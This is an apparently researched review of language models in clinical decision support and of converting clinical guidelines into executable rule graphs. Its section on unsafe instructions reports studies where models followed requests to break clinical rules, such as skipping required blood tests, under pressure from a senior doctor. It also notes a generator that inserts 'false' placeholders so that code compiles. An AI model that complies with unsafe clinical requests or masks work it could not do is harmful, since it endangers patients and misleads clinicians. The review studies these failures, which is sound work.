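Models also act too soon outside cancer care. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models recognised that they couldn't yet decide 5.2% of the time when given a complete history, and only 13.8% of the time when given a fifth of one. If the diabetes patient's two kidney values had no dates, a safe answer would depend on the model recognising that it couldn't yet decide.

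### Unsafe instructions and safety reminders

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, *Communications Medicine*, September 2026) tested how 20 models respond when a person asks them to break a clinical rule. The study used 501 variations on 50 invented hospital scenarios, plus 100 cases built from real discharge recommendations. In one discharge case, the previous day's notes call for repeat blood tests within a week, but someone asks the model to reduce workload by not arranging them. The model chooses among four actions, two harmful and two safe.

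Some prompts added pressure, such as a direct order from a senior doctor, a promise to take the blame or a threat of a bad evaluation. Some also added a short safety reminder, such as an instruction to verify or escalate if any choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

The reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved, according to Market Business News. The average hides a large difference between the two sets of cases:

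| Cases | Harmful choices without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Real discharge recommendations | 46.6% | 24.5% |

About five-sixths of the responses came from the invented scenarios, so the headline figures mostly reflect those. Omar and colleagues suggest that the discharge cases were harder because an unsafe request looks legitimate when it is worded routinely.

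Without a reminder, models chose a harmful action in 17.6% of responses when a senior doctor gave the order and in 16.1% when the prompt added no pressure, a smaller difference than the study's title suggests. Both prompts included the unsafe request, which was apparently enough on its own to produce most of the harmful choices. The full counts are in the supplement, Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*.

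The answer format may also have made the reminders more effective. One of the safe answers often begins with the word "escalate", so a reminder to escalate nearly identifies it. In a real workflow, the model would have to generate the safe action itself.

Multiple-choice tests can also distort results in the other direction, by making models look less safe. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), which isn't limited to medicine, found that models gave more unsafe responses when forced to pick from a set of harmful options. Adding an option to refuse helped stronger models far more than it helped Llama 3.1 8B. The effect should be smaller in Omar and colleagues' cases, which always included safe answers. Omar's team also shuffled the answers, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced harmful AI choices*, so a habit of picking the first one can't explain the result. The fever triage test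 also limited models to fixed choices, but models in the simulated general practice wrote their own questions, diagnoses and plans and still missed many referrals.

Another safeguard is to ask the model several times and keep only the recommendations that recur. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tried this on 21 models that had read a clinician's faulty reasoning. Ten of the models never consistently repeated a suggestion serious enough to risk death, so a majority vote would have removed all such suggestions. Some would have remained after a vote with the other 11 models.

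Repetition also matters when testing a reminder. Omar and colleagues ran each combination of case and prompt ten times. Market Business News reports that all ten answers fell in the same category for 80.4% of the combinations. Some of the others produced both safe and harmful answers.

Reminders are easy to add, and they achieve a useful reduction in harmful choices, from 46.6% to 24.5% of discharge cases. The remaining rate may be tolerable for soft recommendations that a clinician will review, but it is far too high for contraindications.

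### Newer and larger models

The most alarming figures come from small models. Llama 3.1 8B downgraded 77 emergencies, and Qwen2.5 7B missed 89.6% of referrals, but these results are weak evidence of how the models hospitals would choose now would perform. The larger Qwen2.5 72B missed fewer referrals (54.7%), but it also failed to manage 52.8% of the patients it could have treated, up from 21.1% for the 7B version. Part of the improvement therefore came from a greater tendency to refer patients in general.

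The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to dismiss because both were among the leading models in the first half of 2026. Newer versions weren't reliably safer. On the oncology guideline items, Gemini got worse, and GLM-5.1 showed no statistically significant improvement over GLM-5. GLM-5.1 did improve on the colorectal cases, from 20.7% to 33.8%.

The reminder study can't settle the matter because it isn't clear which models it tested. The preprint describes a mix of proprietary, open-source and medical models and refers readers to the supplement for a list, but the supplement doesn't contain one. Market Business News describes the models in the published version as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

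The newest models named in the four studies, including GPT-5.5, came out in April 2026, so the rates don't carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, October 2026), a university announcement, reports that even advanced models fell short on key measures of safety and trustworthiness in medicine. But studies take months to publish, so the models tested may be older than the announcement's date suggests.

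Better models will probably make fewer errors from missing knowledge, but it is less certain that they will get better at recognizing when to stop, refer or refuse. In these studies, the models with the most medical knowledge were not reliably better at this.

### From a violation to a harmed patient

No patient received treatment in any of the four studies, and the violations differ greatly in seriousness. In the reminder study, leaving a laxative out of the discharge instructions and skipping the required steps after a critical head scan both count as harmful choices.

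Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, summarise a study that did follow patients, at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. A language model advised the clinicians, and its recommendations were actively harmful in 7.8% of encounters. Inappropriate medication was the most common problem. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, yet follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. This is only partly reassuring, because many wrong prescriptions do no lasting damage, and a rare but severe injury might not appear until many more patients had received the advice.

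In a cluster-randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 encounters in which the system had raised a red alert about what the clinician had documented. They rated 4.2% of the model's outputs as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and judged the clinicians' own decisions unjustified in 71.6% of the encounters. The 71.6% isn't a general error rate for clinicians, because the alerts had selected encounters that looked wrong. A model's violation rate means little without a human rate on the same cases, which Omar and colleagues didn't collect. The trial found no evidence that the system improved or worsened prescribing.

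PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that 76.6% of the severely harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test or treatment. A check that only blocks contraindicated drugs would catch none of these. It would keep metformin from the patient with an eGFR of 27, but it wouldn't flag a plan that included no other treatment for the diabetes.

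## How is a written guideline turned into an executable graph?

The kidney advice on the metformin label is a few sentences long, and a programmer could turn it into a graph in an afternoon. But it's unclear whether the advice for readings between 30 and 45 covers a reading of exactly 45, and the programmer has to decide before the software can run. A full guideline raises many more questions like this, and the information needed to answer them may be in a table, a footnote or another chapter.

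The steps are roughly the same whether people or language models do the work. They find the passages that contain decisions, name each condition and its possible values, draw the branches, and link the terms to the standard codes in hospital records. Testers then run patient cases through every path, and clinicians approve the result. Finally, the team freezes that version so that the rules in use are the ones the clinicians approved. Lu and colleagues, for example, had coding models draft their rules, but tested, reviewed and froze them before the evaluation.

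### Finding the decisions and drawing the branches

Many pages of a guideline contain only references, author lists and administrative text, with no decisions to extract. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which reads page images as well as text, to set these pages aside. The model divides the remaining pages into chunks, looking one page ahead before each cut to make it less likely to split a table. For each chunk, it lists the entry points and endpoints. It then works forward from the entry points, generating each next step and the condition that leads to it, until every branch reaches a listed endpoint.

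One chunk's endpoint is often the next chunk's entry point, so the same node can appear twice. Software finds nodes with similar wording, the model checks whether they mean the same thing, and the software merges the duplicates and reattaches their edges.

Kilic and colleagues tested the method on a single prostate cancer guideline, for which human reviewers had prepared a reference graph. The merged graph contained 49 of the reference's 56 edges (87.5%), but it had 71 edges in all, so the reference supported only 69.0% of them. It found 30 of the 32 reference nodes and added 22 others. The best earlier method found 16.1% of the edges. This is a large improvement, but somebody still has to correct the graph. An unsupported edge can lead to a treatment that the guideline doesn't recommend for that patient, and a missing edge may be the only route to a contraindication. The separate chunks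 had 50 supported edges between them and the merged graph kept 49, so most of the errors arose when the model read the individual chunks, not when they were merged.

Exceptions are a particular problem for any method that reads in chunks, because a rule and its exception may be many pages apart. In *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, Zhou and Chen (2026) collect every definition in the document first and attach the relevant ones to each chunk. After the model has drafted the rules, it groups those that share clinical features and rewrites any rule that an exception elsewhere affects. Each rule has the form

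e = (s, φ, T, π)

where s is the state the patient must already be in, φ is a logical combination of conditions, and T is the set of states or outcomes the rule leads to. The last term, π, records whether the rule determines the outcome, merely supports it or rules it out. A graph in this form can keep a contraindication distinct from a soft recommendation.

On three radiology guidelines, the source text supported 489 of 490 conditions and 266 of 276 rules in the graphs. Part of the advantage over Guideline2Graph probably comes from a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. The scores also aren't comparable, because Zhou and Chen checked only whether the rules in the graph were right, not whether any were missing. A graph that omitted half the guideline's exceptions could still score 100%.

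### Naming the conditions

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes guidelines for England and Wales. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues at Imperial College London converted NICE guidance on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer in three steps. Claude Opus 4.5 first listed the constants, which are the diseases, symptoms and procedures in the text. It then defined predicates, which are relations such as "the patient has" and "the clinician should offer". Finally, it wrote rules using these constants and predicates. A clinician can correct the list of constants before a mistake there spreads into the rules.

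The rules are in answer set programming, a language for stating what follows from which conditions. One example in the paper is:

`offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice")`

The part after the symbol `:-` is the condition, and the part before it is the conclusion. If nothing comes before the symbol, the conditions must not all be true together. This form suits a hard rule. For example, a constraint against combining metformin and an eGFR below 30 would prevent the solver from returning any answer that contained both.

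Three clinicians compared each rule with its source sentence in the guideline, using a plain-English version of the rule to help. They judged most of the translations correct and found very little invented content. For the pancreatic guideline, the model's only invention was to change an ordinary CT scan to a "pancreatic protocol CT", a phrase common in the surrounding text. Most errors were omissions, where the model dropped adjectives such as "urgent" or wrote that a patient needed surveillance without specifying that it was for pancreatic cancer.

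Writing the rules in three steps didn't clearly make them more accurate. For lung cancer, the model did about as well when it wrote the rules in a single step from the same examples, although it left more statements untranslated. The main benefit of the three steps is that people can inspect them.

The team also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions. On average, 89% of the recommendations were correct, and they covered 77% of those that the guideline called for. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 82.5%. Most errors came from patient facts that the model missed or added when it read the descriptions, rather than from the rules. But the 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the remaining third went untested.

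Conditions in insurance rules can be very precise. *GuideTree* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts official Chinese guidelines for reviewing medical records and claims. To qualify under type 2 diabetes, a patient needs a diagnosis from a secondary or higher-level hospital, a history of at least one year, at least one complication, and laboratory evidence, such as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L on three or more occasions. A reviewer can answer yes or no to each condition by checking particular types of document.

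GuideTree also decides how finely to divide a compound condition. It scores each possible split by

U = ΔI − λΔC − μΔΩ

where ΔI is the uncertainty that the split removes, ΔC is the added cost in reading and time, and ΔΩ is the growth of the tree. The weights λ and μ determine how much cost and size matter. Software keeps making the best available split until none has a positive score or it reaches a set budget. On four review tasks, the resulting trees had F1 scores of 84.5 to 92.8, within 0.6 points of trees that experts had written by hand. These guidelines were unusually easy to convert, though, because their authors had already specified most of the thresholds and evidence.

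### Standard codes and Clinical Quality Language

A rule that tests for an eGFR below 30 works only if the software can find the eGFR in the hospital's records. With the Arden Syntax, each hospital had to write the link between rule and records itself. Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a standard from the health data organisation HL7, can work with several shared data models. One of them, FHIR, is also an HL7 standard and defines how a record stores items such as laboratory results and prescriptions. Vocabularies such as SNOMED CT give each clinical concept a fixed code.

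People write CQL as readable definitions, such as one that fetches the patient's latest eGFR and tests whether it is below 30. A compiler translates these definitions into the Expression Logical Model, which machines execute. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) notes that American national quality programmes have widely adopted CQL, but that experts must still translate ambiguous exclusion criteria into strict logic by hand.

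Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PathWISE*, try to automate this for flowcharts. They used five cancer pathways from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and four language-model agents share the work with ordinary software:

1. A vision agent reads the boxes, arrows, colours and type styles into a graph.
2. Software traces every route from a start box to an end box, and flags isolated boxes and dead ends.
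3. An audit agent tries to express each box in CQL and reports vague terms, missing thresholds and contradictions.
4. A generator agent writes the definitions. It takes codes from an approved dictionary and inserts a request for human mapping if the dictionary has no match.
5. The official CQL compiler checks the file. If it finds errors, the generator receives the messages and tries again, up to three times.
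6. A routing agent combines the definitions into one rule for each route.

Abioye and colleagues ran this with three combinations of Claude and Gemini models. All 15 resulting libraries compiled, but at best 48.9% of the boxes passed the audit. The libraries still compiled because the generator writes "false" for a box it can't compute, and "false" is valid CQL.

The placeholder can be dangerous. The routing rules join the conditions along a route with "and", so a single "false" disables the whole route. In a graph of the metformin label, a "false" in place of the kidney test would treat the patient's eGFR as not below 30 and lead to the branch that allows the drug. PathWISE shows the clinician a warning about each uncomputable box, so safety depends heavily on whether the clinician acts on it. Of 25 synthetic patients, the system routed 18 correctly and attached requests for human review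 to the other seven.

Those 25 patients covered few of the possible routes. The lung pathway had five test patients and, by the paper's main count, 234 routes, though a second table lists 454. The software that traces routes always produces the same list from the same graph, so the most likely explanation for the two counts is that the vision models extracted different graphs from the same flowchart.

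The audit results also depended heavily on the model. On the colorectal flowchart, 50 of 73 boxes passed when Claude audited them, whichever model had read the chart, but only one passed when Gemini both read the chart and audited it. A hospital couldn't tell from a low pass rate alone whether its flowchart was badly written or the auditing model was too strict.

### Trees that a language model evaluates

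Some systems convert the guideline into a tree but use a language model to evaluate each condition. *CPGPrompt*, by Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), does this with guidelines on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer. A model drafts the tree in sections, and people check it against the guideline. For each patient, software starts at the top of the tree and sends GPT-4o a yes-or-no question at every node, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache. If a node requires two of three features, the software sends a separate question about each one and counts the yes answers. It logs every question and answer.

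The same record can produce different answers on different runs, so this isn't a rule executor. The model can still answer a question wrongly, but it is limited to small questions of fact and can't skip a node to override the guideline.

Deng and colleagues tested CPGPrompt on 323 synthetic patient notes. Precision is the share of the system's referrals that were right, and recall is the share of necessary referrals that it made:

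| Guideline | Precision, refer or not | Recall, refer or not | F1, exact pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Lower back pain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The perfect recall is weak evidence of safety. All 99 back pain notes and 91 of the 96 prostate notes counted as referrals, so a program that referred everyone would also have had perfect recall. Thirty of the headache notes didn't need a referral, but judging by the precision figure, the system referred about 70% of those patients. It often mishandled negative findings such as "denies neurological deficits" and tended to stop early, at the urgent conditions near the top of the tree.

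The test could not reliably detect conversion errors either, because a model had generated the notes from the trees. If a tree omitted a condition, the notes and the expected answers would probably omit it too. However, three clinicians reviewed ten notes per guideline and found no major errors.

Zhou and Chen also use a model to judge the conditions, but theirs scores the possible answers without writing any text. The model classified 90.8% of 347 cases correctly with the graph and 57.3% without it. GPT-4o with retrieved guideline passages classified 80.1% correctly, but GPT-4o is an old baseline.

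*LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) describes a CQL engine modified to send a language model a yes-or-no question whenever a rule refers to free text. Two locally run models answered with 72% and 93% accuracy. Structured data still goes through the ordinary engine, so a hospital could confine its hard rules to structured fields and use the model only for the rest.

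### Rules written from a model's memory

A model can also write rules without a guideline, using what it learned in training. Researchers at Deakin University and Alfred Health in Melbourne tested this in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026). Eight models wrote Python rules that sorted Covid patients into red, amber, green or "uncertain". The team ran the rules on 3,277 assessments of 109 patients and compared the results with those from rules that senior clinicians had written for the hospital.

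At first the prompts didn't list the hospital's variables, and only six of the 20 rule sets that the team tried to score used variables comparable to the hospital's. The best of those six agreed with the hospital's triage 26.4% of the time. Once the prompts listed the variables, average agreement ranged from 31.6% to 81.7%, depending on the model and the prompt. The highest average came from Grok-4, with a sequence of prompts that asked for a clinical protocol, then monitoring rules, then code.

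Results varied widely around the averages. When Claude 4 Sonnet received the same prompt ten times, its rule sets agreed with the hospital's triage between 2.3% and 85.3% of the time. Seven of the eight models also wrote far too few rules, with medians between 4 and 9 compared with the hospital's 41. Many of the generated rule sets never assigned "uncertain" to patients with missing data.

Newer models would probably do better, and agreement with one hospital's rules isn't the same as correct triage. But a rule that a model writes from memory has no source sentence, so a reviewer can't check it the way the Imperial clinicians checked theirs. Sivasothy and colleagues suggest using such rules only as a first draft for clinicians to refine.

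### Wording that resists conversion

Vague wording is the most common obstacle. PathWISE reported 544 problems in five flowcharts, a total that counts each flowchart three times, once for each combination of models. In every combination, more than three-quarters of the problems were ambiguities. The lung pathway gives no threshold for "high risk of lung cancer" and no criteria for when further investigation is "indicated". A model could easily supply a plausible threshold, but that threshold would be clinical policy that no guideline committee had approved.

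Even a term that looks precise can cause errors. The guideline supported all 123 rules in Zhou and Chen's thyroid graph, yet this graph had the lowest accuracy of the three, at 85.4%. In 11 cases the model treated "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", which put the patient in a higher risk group. The graph's definitions didn't explain how the three terms differ, which a radiologist would already know.

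Guideline authors also leave things unstated because they expect a clinician to fill them in. The lung flowchart marks treatment milestones at days 28 and 49 with red boxes but doesn't explain the color. Missing patient data is more dangerous. Gupta and colleagues warn that real records are often incomplete, and answer set programming normally treats any fact absent from the patient state as false. If a patient has no eGFR on record, a simple test for "eGFR below 30" comes out false and metformin appears to be allowed. The condition needs a third value, "unknown", with its own branch, which might lead to an order for a blood test.

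Several of these systems have trouble representing order and timing. The NICE guideline recommends a particular scan before draining the bile duct, but the Imperial system consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step, so it lost the order. The back pain guideline distinguishes a first episode within 12 weeks from pain that hasn't improved after one to six weeks, and CPGPrompt sometimes confused the two. Similarly, a graph that stores only the latest eGFR can't apply the metformin label's advice at an eGFR of 40, because that advice depends on whether the patient already takes the drug.

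### One error, many patients

Suppose that the conversion loses the word "starting", which is just the sort of omission that Gupta and colleagues found most often. The label's advice against starting metformin between 30 and 45 becomes advice against metformin between 30 and 45. The rule executor will now recommend stopping the drug for every patient who takes it and has an eGFR in that range. A model reasoning freely might make this mistake with some patients and not with others. The executor makes it every time, and each recommendation carries a reference to the label, which makes it look trustworthy. (The repetition has one advantage: a single correction fixes the fault for everyone.)

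Most automatic checks would miss this error because the code compiles and every path still reaches an endpoint. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a system that turns each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a Python function, and checks that the function matches the tree. If the word was already missing from the tree, the function would still match the tree, and test patients generated from the tree would also pass.

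A clinician who can read the rule and compare it with the original sentence has a much better chance of catching errors. *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* describes a useful format for this, in which plain sentences contain only medical concepts, numerical limits, and the words "and", "or" and "not". Both clinicians and programmers can follow these sentences. The first conversion contained many errors in the logic and the medical concepts, and the format allowed clinicians to review it.

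Test patients also help if someone writes them from the guideline without looking at the graph. For metformin, the dozen or so cases should include eGFR values of 29, 30, 44, 45 and 46, each for a patient starting the drug and a patient already taking it, and a patient with no eGFR. Testing a lung cancer pathway with hundreds of routes as thoroughly would take far more work, so a hospital might start with the routes that contain hard rules.

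A faithful conversion copies a guideline's errors into the software, so auditing the guideline itself can find errors that comparing the two would miss. PathWISE flagged a contradiction in the colorectal pathway over the threshold for FIT, a stool test for hidden blood, and an NHS England team that independently reviewed the same flowcharts found it too. The team also reported 18 structural problems, such as ambiguous or incomplete routes, which PathWISE can detect only indirectly. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026), two models checked 28 recently updated German-language cancer guidelines. They found invalid scoring formulas and incorrect staging definitions, which the researchers then verified by hand.

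### Keeping the graph current

A frozen graph goes out of date when the guideline changes. Knauer and colleagues counted 30 substantive changes between the 2021 and 2025 versions of one lymphoma guideline. About two months before the new version appeared, they asked two models with web search to predict the changes. The models scored 37% and 40%, and often presented early or foreign evidence as settled practice. An agent that revised a hospital's rules on its own from new research would therefore introduce changes the guideline committee hadn't made. It makes more sense to wait for the official revision and convert that.

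Ge and colleagues describe a workable procedure for correcting GuideTree between revisions. When it makes a wrong decision, they trace the error to a particular check and patch only that check. The patch must pass a fixed set of test cases before release, and each release has a version number and a change log. In chronic disease review, patches resolved about half of 42 failures. Five of the failures came from ambiguities in the policy itself. No patch fixed those, and people had to decide what the policy meant.

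A fixed test set can become outdated when medical guidance changes. If a new drug label changed the metformin threshold, some of the old expected answers would be wrong, and the correct update would fail the tests. Whoever revises the rule also has to revise its test cases, and a clinician has to approve both. A revision can also bring one guideline into conflict with another, which tests on a single graph won't detect.

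## Does a rule executor decide better than a model that reasons?

Once a guideline is written as a graph, either ordinary software (a rule executor) or a language model can follow it from a patient's facts to a decision. Lu and colleagues compared the two on lung cancer patients. Given the same facts, the rule executor chose the reference treatment scenario in 79.9% of cases, and the best-prompted model did so in 59.5%. However, the models were small, and the executor's score fell sharply when a model supplied the facts in a looser form.

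### How MedDEx divides the work

Lu and colleagues call their system MedDEx, short for Medical Decision Execution. A language model first reads the record and fills in a patient state. A rule executor then runs the guideline on that state, and the model writes a treatment plan from the part of the guideline the executor selected.

Each guideline becomes a "rule pack":

B = (P, F, G)

P is the list of conditions that the model must fill in from the record, such as whether a surgeon has already removed the tumour. Each condition has a fixed set of allowed values, so the model can't answer in free text. F contains rules that calculate further values from raw facts, and G is the guideline graph.

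Cancer care needs the calculations in F because treatment depends on the TNM stage, which combines the tumour's size and reach (T), its spread to nearby lymph nodes (N) and its spread to distant parts of the body (M). The model reports the tumour's size, the structures it has invaded and the affected nodes, and a calculator applies the published staging rules. For T, the calculator starts with the size and raises the category if, for example, the tumour has grown into the chest wall. For M, it ignores findings that the record describes as uncertain or benign.

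In symbols, a case runs as follows:

1. (ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P)
2. s = ŝ ∪ F(e)
3. O = R(s)
4. y = M(WRITE, x, s, G_O)

The language model, M, reads the patient's record, x, and produces condition values, ŝ, and raw evidence, e. The software adds the calculated values to make the full patient state, s. The executor, R, returns O, the set of decisions that the guideline permits for this patient. The model then receives the matching guideline content, G_O, and writes the plan, y.

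To find O, the executor starts at the graph's entry node, v_0, and repeatedly applies a transition function:

v_{t+1} = δ(v_t, s)

The function takes the current node and the patient state and returns the next node. When the executor reaches a final node, v_T, it looks up the decisions permitted there, O = λ(v_T). If O contains only one decision, the guideline determines the outcome, but if it contains several, the model chooses among them when it writes the plan.

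### The metformin patient in a small graph

The kidney advice on the metformin label would make a very small rule pack. Suppose the diabetes patient isn't taking metformin yet, and the system can start metformin, choose another drug or order a kidney test. Three nodes are enough:

- **v_0: Is there a current eGFR?** If not, O contains only the kidney test. If so, go to v_1.
- **v_1: Is it below 30?** If so, O contains only another drug. If not, go to v_2.
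- **v_2: Is it below 45?** Either way, O contains both metformin and another drug. If the answer is yes, the label's advice against starting metformin goes to the model as well.

The hard rule at v_1 removes metformin from O. The soft recommendation at v_2 leaves it in and gives the model something to weigh.

With the correct eGFR of 27, the executor goes from v_0 to v_1 and stops. The model can't decide that 27 is close enough to 30, because metformin isn't among the options it receives. With the old value of 52, the executor continues to v_2 and returns both options, without the advice against starting metformin. The executor applies the label correctly both times, but in the second run the outdated eGFR kept the contraindication from applying, and the log shows a normal path to a permitted prescription.

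Separating raw evidence from calculated values suggests a way to reduce this risk. The model could report every eGFR with its date, and a rule in F could select the latest. Given 52 from a two-year-old letter and 27 from last week's laboratory report, the rule would select 27. The model would still have to get the dates right. If it used the date the letter was scanned into the record, the rule could select 52.

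The writing stage is also weak because the model still receives the whole record, x, and no step in the formula compares the finished plan with O. If an old note describes metformin favorably, the model could add the drug to the plan even though the executor excluded it. To enforce a hard rule, software would also have to check the plan or the resulting order.

### The same facts, decided two ways

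Most comparisons between medical AI systems change several things at once, so it's hard to tell which one caused the difference. Lu and colleagues ran one experiment that changed only what made the decision. It used LungCURE, a set of 1,000 lung cancer cases in Chinese and English. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled the set from records in China for *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment*.

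The rule pack for LungCURE sorts patients into nine treatment scenarios from American and Chinese guidelines. One covers care after successful surgery, for instance, and another covers the first treatment of metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body) with a mutation that drugs can target. The model and the executor each received the same patient state and the reference stage, and had to pick a scenario. Lu and colleagues then tried increasingly elaborate ways of prompting the model:

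| How the scenario was chosen | All cases | Non-metastatic | Metastatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Adding the guideline's entry rules, word for word | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Adding step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Adding nine worked examples | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Adding a vote over five attempts | 36.1% | 58.2% | 12.5% |
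| Restricting the output, without reasoning | 12.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The written rules improved the model's performance a great deal, but nothing added after them improved it overall. The worked examples made it much worse, even though Lu and colleagues had labelled them with the rule executor's decisions.

Nearly all of the executor's advantage came from metastatic cases. For the other patients, a model that had only the list of scenarios came within about four points of the executor. The metastatic branch requires checking more conditions in a fixed order: whether the tumour has a targetable mutation, whether it has progressed after earlier treatment, and whether there are only a few metastases. A model that skips one of these checks selects a neighbouring scenario. With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the right broad group of scenarios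 in 94.2% of cases, as often as the executor did. Its remaining errors came from choosing the wrong scenario within the right group.

Constrained decoding forces the model to answer in an allowed form. With it, accuracy was 12.0%, barely better than the 11.1% expected from choosing at random among the nine scenarios. Lu and colleagues also removed the step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the restriction alone affected accuracy. A list of allowed answers stops a model from inventing a tenth scenario but doesn't stop it from choosing the wrong one. Likewise, an agent that may answer only "start metformin" or "choose another drug" can still start metformin at an eGFR of 27.

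A keyword program derived the reference answers from clinicians' plans, so a disagreement with them could reflect a departure from the guideline or a parsing error. Lu and colleagues say the treating clinicians wrote these plans. Hao and colleagues say senior clinicians wrote them for the benchmark, using structured facts such as the stage and mutations and strictly following the guidelines. If Hao and colleagues are right, the clinicians worked in much the same way as MedDEx, which would favour the executor. The 20-point gap is probably too large for this to explain entirely, but it shows only that the executor agrees better with guidelines, not that it provides better care.

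### Results on complete cases

In the full tests, the model also had to read the case and write the answer. The comparison included a single call to the model, as well as MedAgents and MDAgents, the simulated medical teams that vote or discuss. Guideline-RAG retrieves relevant guideline passages for the model, while MA-RAG compares several candidate answers and looks up evidence where they disagree. DermAgent uses a language model as planner, executor and critic. Every method had the same guideline knowledge and the same underlying model.

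Besides LungCURE, Lu and colleagues used two benchmarks built from decision trees. *MedGUIDE* (2025) contains multiple-choice questions that follow American guidelines for 17 cancers. For MEGA-CDP, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 turn guidelines into trees and write a patient case for each path. The test set has 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines. With Qwen3-8B as the model, the results were:

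| Method | MedGUIDE, correct | MEGA-CDP, agreement with conclusion | Model calls per MedGUIDE case | Seconds per MedGUIDE case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 68.8% | 83.2% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Guideline-RAG | 51.7% | 76.0% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| MedAgents | 69.4% | 77.2% | 20.7 | 152.3 |
| MDAgents | 66.0% | 78.6% | 19.4 | 303.9 |
| MA-RAG | 69.3% | 83.7% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| DermAgent | 52.4% | 72.7% | 2.3 | 29.7 |
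| MedDEx | 69.7% | 96.3% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

On MedGUIDE, MedDEx beat MedAgents by only a third of a point. The executor often left several answers open, and the model had to choose among them. The two systems differed much more clearly in the number of model calls, with MedDEx using 2.0 per case and MedAgents using 20.7. Compared with a single model call, MedAgents scored less than a point higher on MedGUIDE and six points lower on MEGA-CDP.

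MedDEx's lead on MEGA-CDP is large, and it was similar with Llama 3.1 8B (92.2%, against 75.0% for the next best method). But Lu and colleagues compiled the rule packs from the same trees that generated the cases, so, as with CPGPrompt's test notes, any misreading of a guideline would appear in both the rules and the expected answers. The other methods had the same guideline knowledge, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a hospital converting a guideline from scratch shouldn't expect 96.3%.

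LungCURE is the harder test because its records describe real patients. Lu and colleagues ran it with three models of seven to eight billion parameters, each in both languages. MedDEx had the highest exact-staging accuracy in all six settings, but it reached only 18.2% to 31.9%. Exact staging is difficult because T, N and M must all be right. In English with Qwen2.5 7B, MedDEx got T right for 52% of patients, N for 71% and M for 67%, but all three for 27%. When the model did its own staging, it got all three right for 8%.

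MedDEx did better on treatment plans. When the systems received the reference stage, its plans agreed best with the clinicians' in five of the six settings. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Chinese, where LCAgent, the system that Hao and colleagues built for LungCURE, scored 65.6 to MedDEx's 60.9. LCAgent also scored higher there when the systems had to work out the stage themselves. A language model assigned these scores. MedDEx was well ahead on drug matching in the same setting, with a precision of 68.6% against 46.5%. Lu and colleagues also used ordinary software instead of a model to compare drug names, and MedDEx came first there too.

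The systems handled one patient's case differently. A surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene (unrelated to eGFR, the kidney measurement), and one of two lymph nodes near the root of the lung contained cancer. MedDEx extracted these facts, calculated the correct stage and reached the branch for treatment after surgery. Like the clinician, it recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation. MedAgents did not choose a treatment setting and suggested chemotherapy or any drug in osimertinib's class. LCAgent missed the affected node but still recommended osimertinib.

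The three benchmarks measure whether a system takes the recommended path, not how often it prescribes a contraindicated drug. The two are related, but a system could agree with the clinicians' plans more often than other systems do and still break more hard rules.

### What the executor depends on

LCAgent also uses rules. Separate agents extract the evidence for T, N and M, a rule-based step combines the results, and software then routes the patient to a treatment scenario. Yet with Qwen2.5 7B in English, its drug precision was 39.5%, compared with 57.1% for the same model with one direct prompt. Lu and colleagues argue that adding a rule executor achieves little if its inputs are a free-text patient profile and a stage predicted by the model.

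Lu and colleagues kept MedDEx's executor fixed and made its inputs progressively worse. With the full system, the executor chose the reference scenario for 67.0% of patients. This fell to 65.3% without the stage calculator and 54.5% without a separate model call to collect the staging evidence. When they also replaced the structured patient state with a free-text profile, it fell to 24.7%. The executor with poor inputs did far worse than the prompted model had with good ones.

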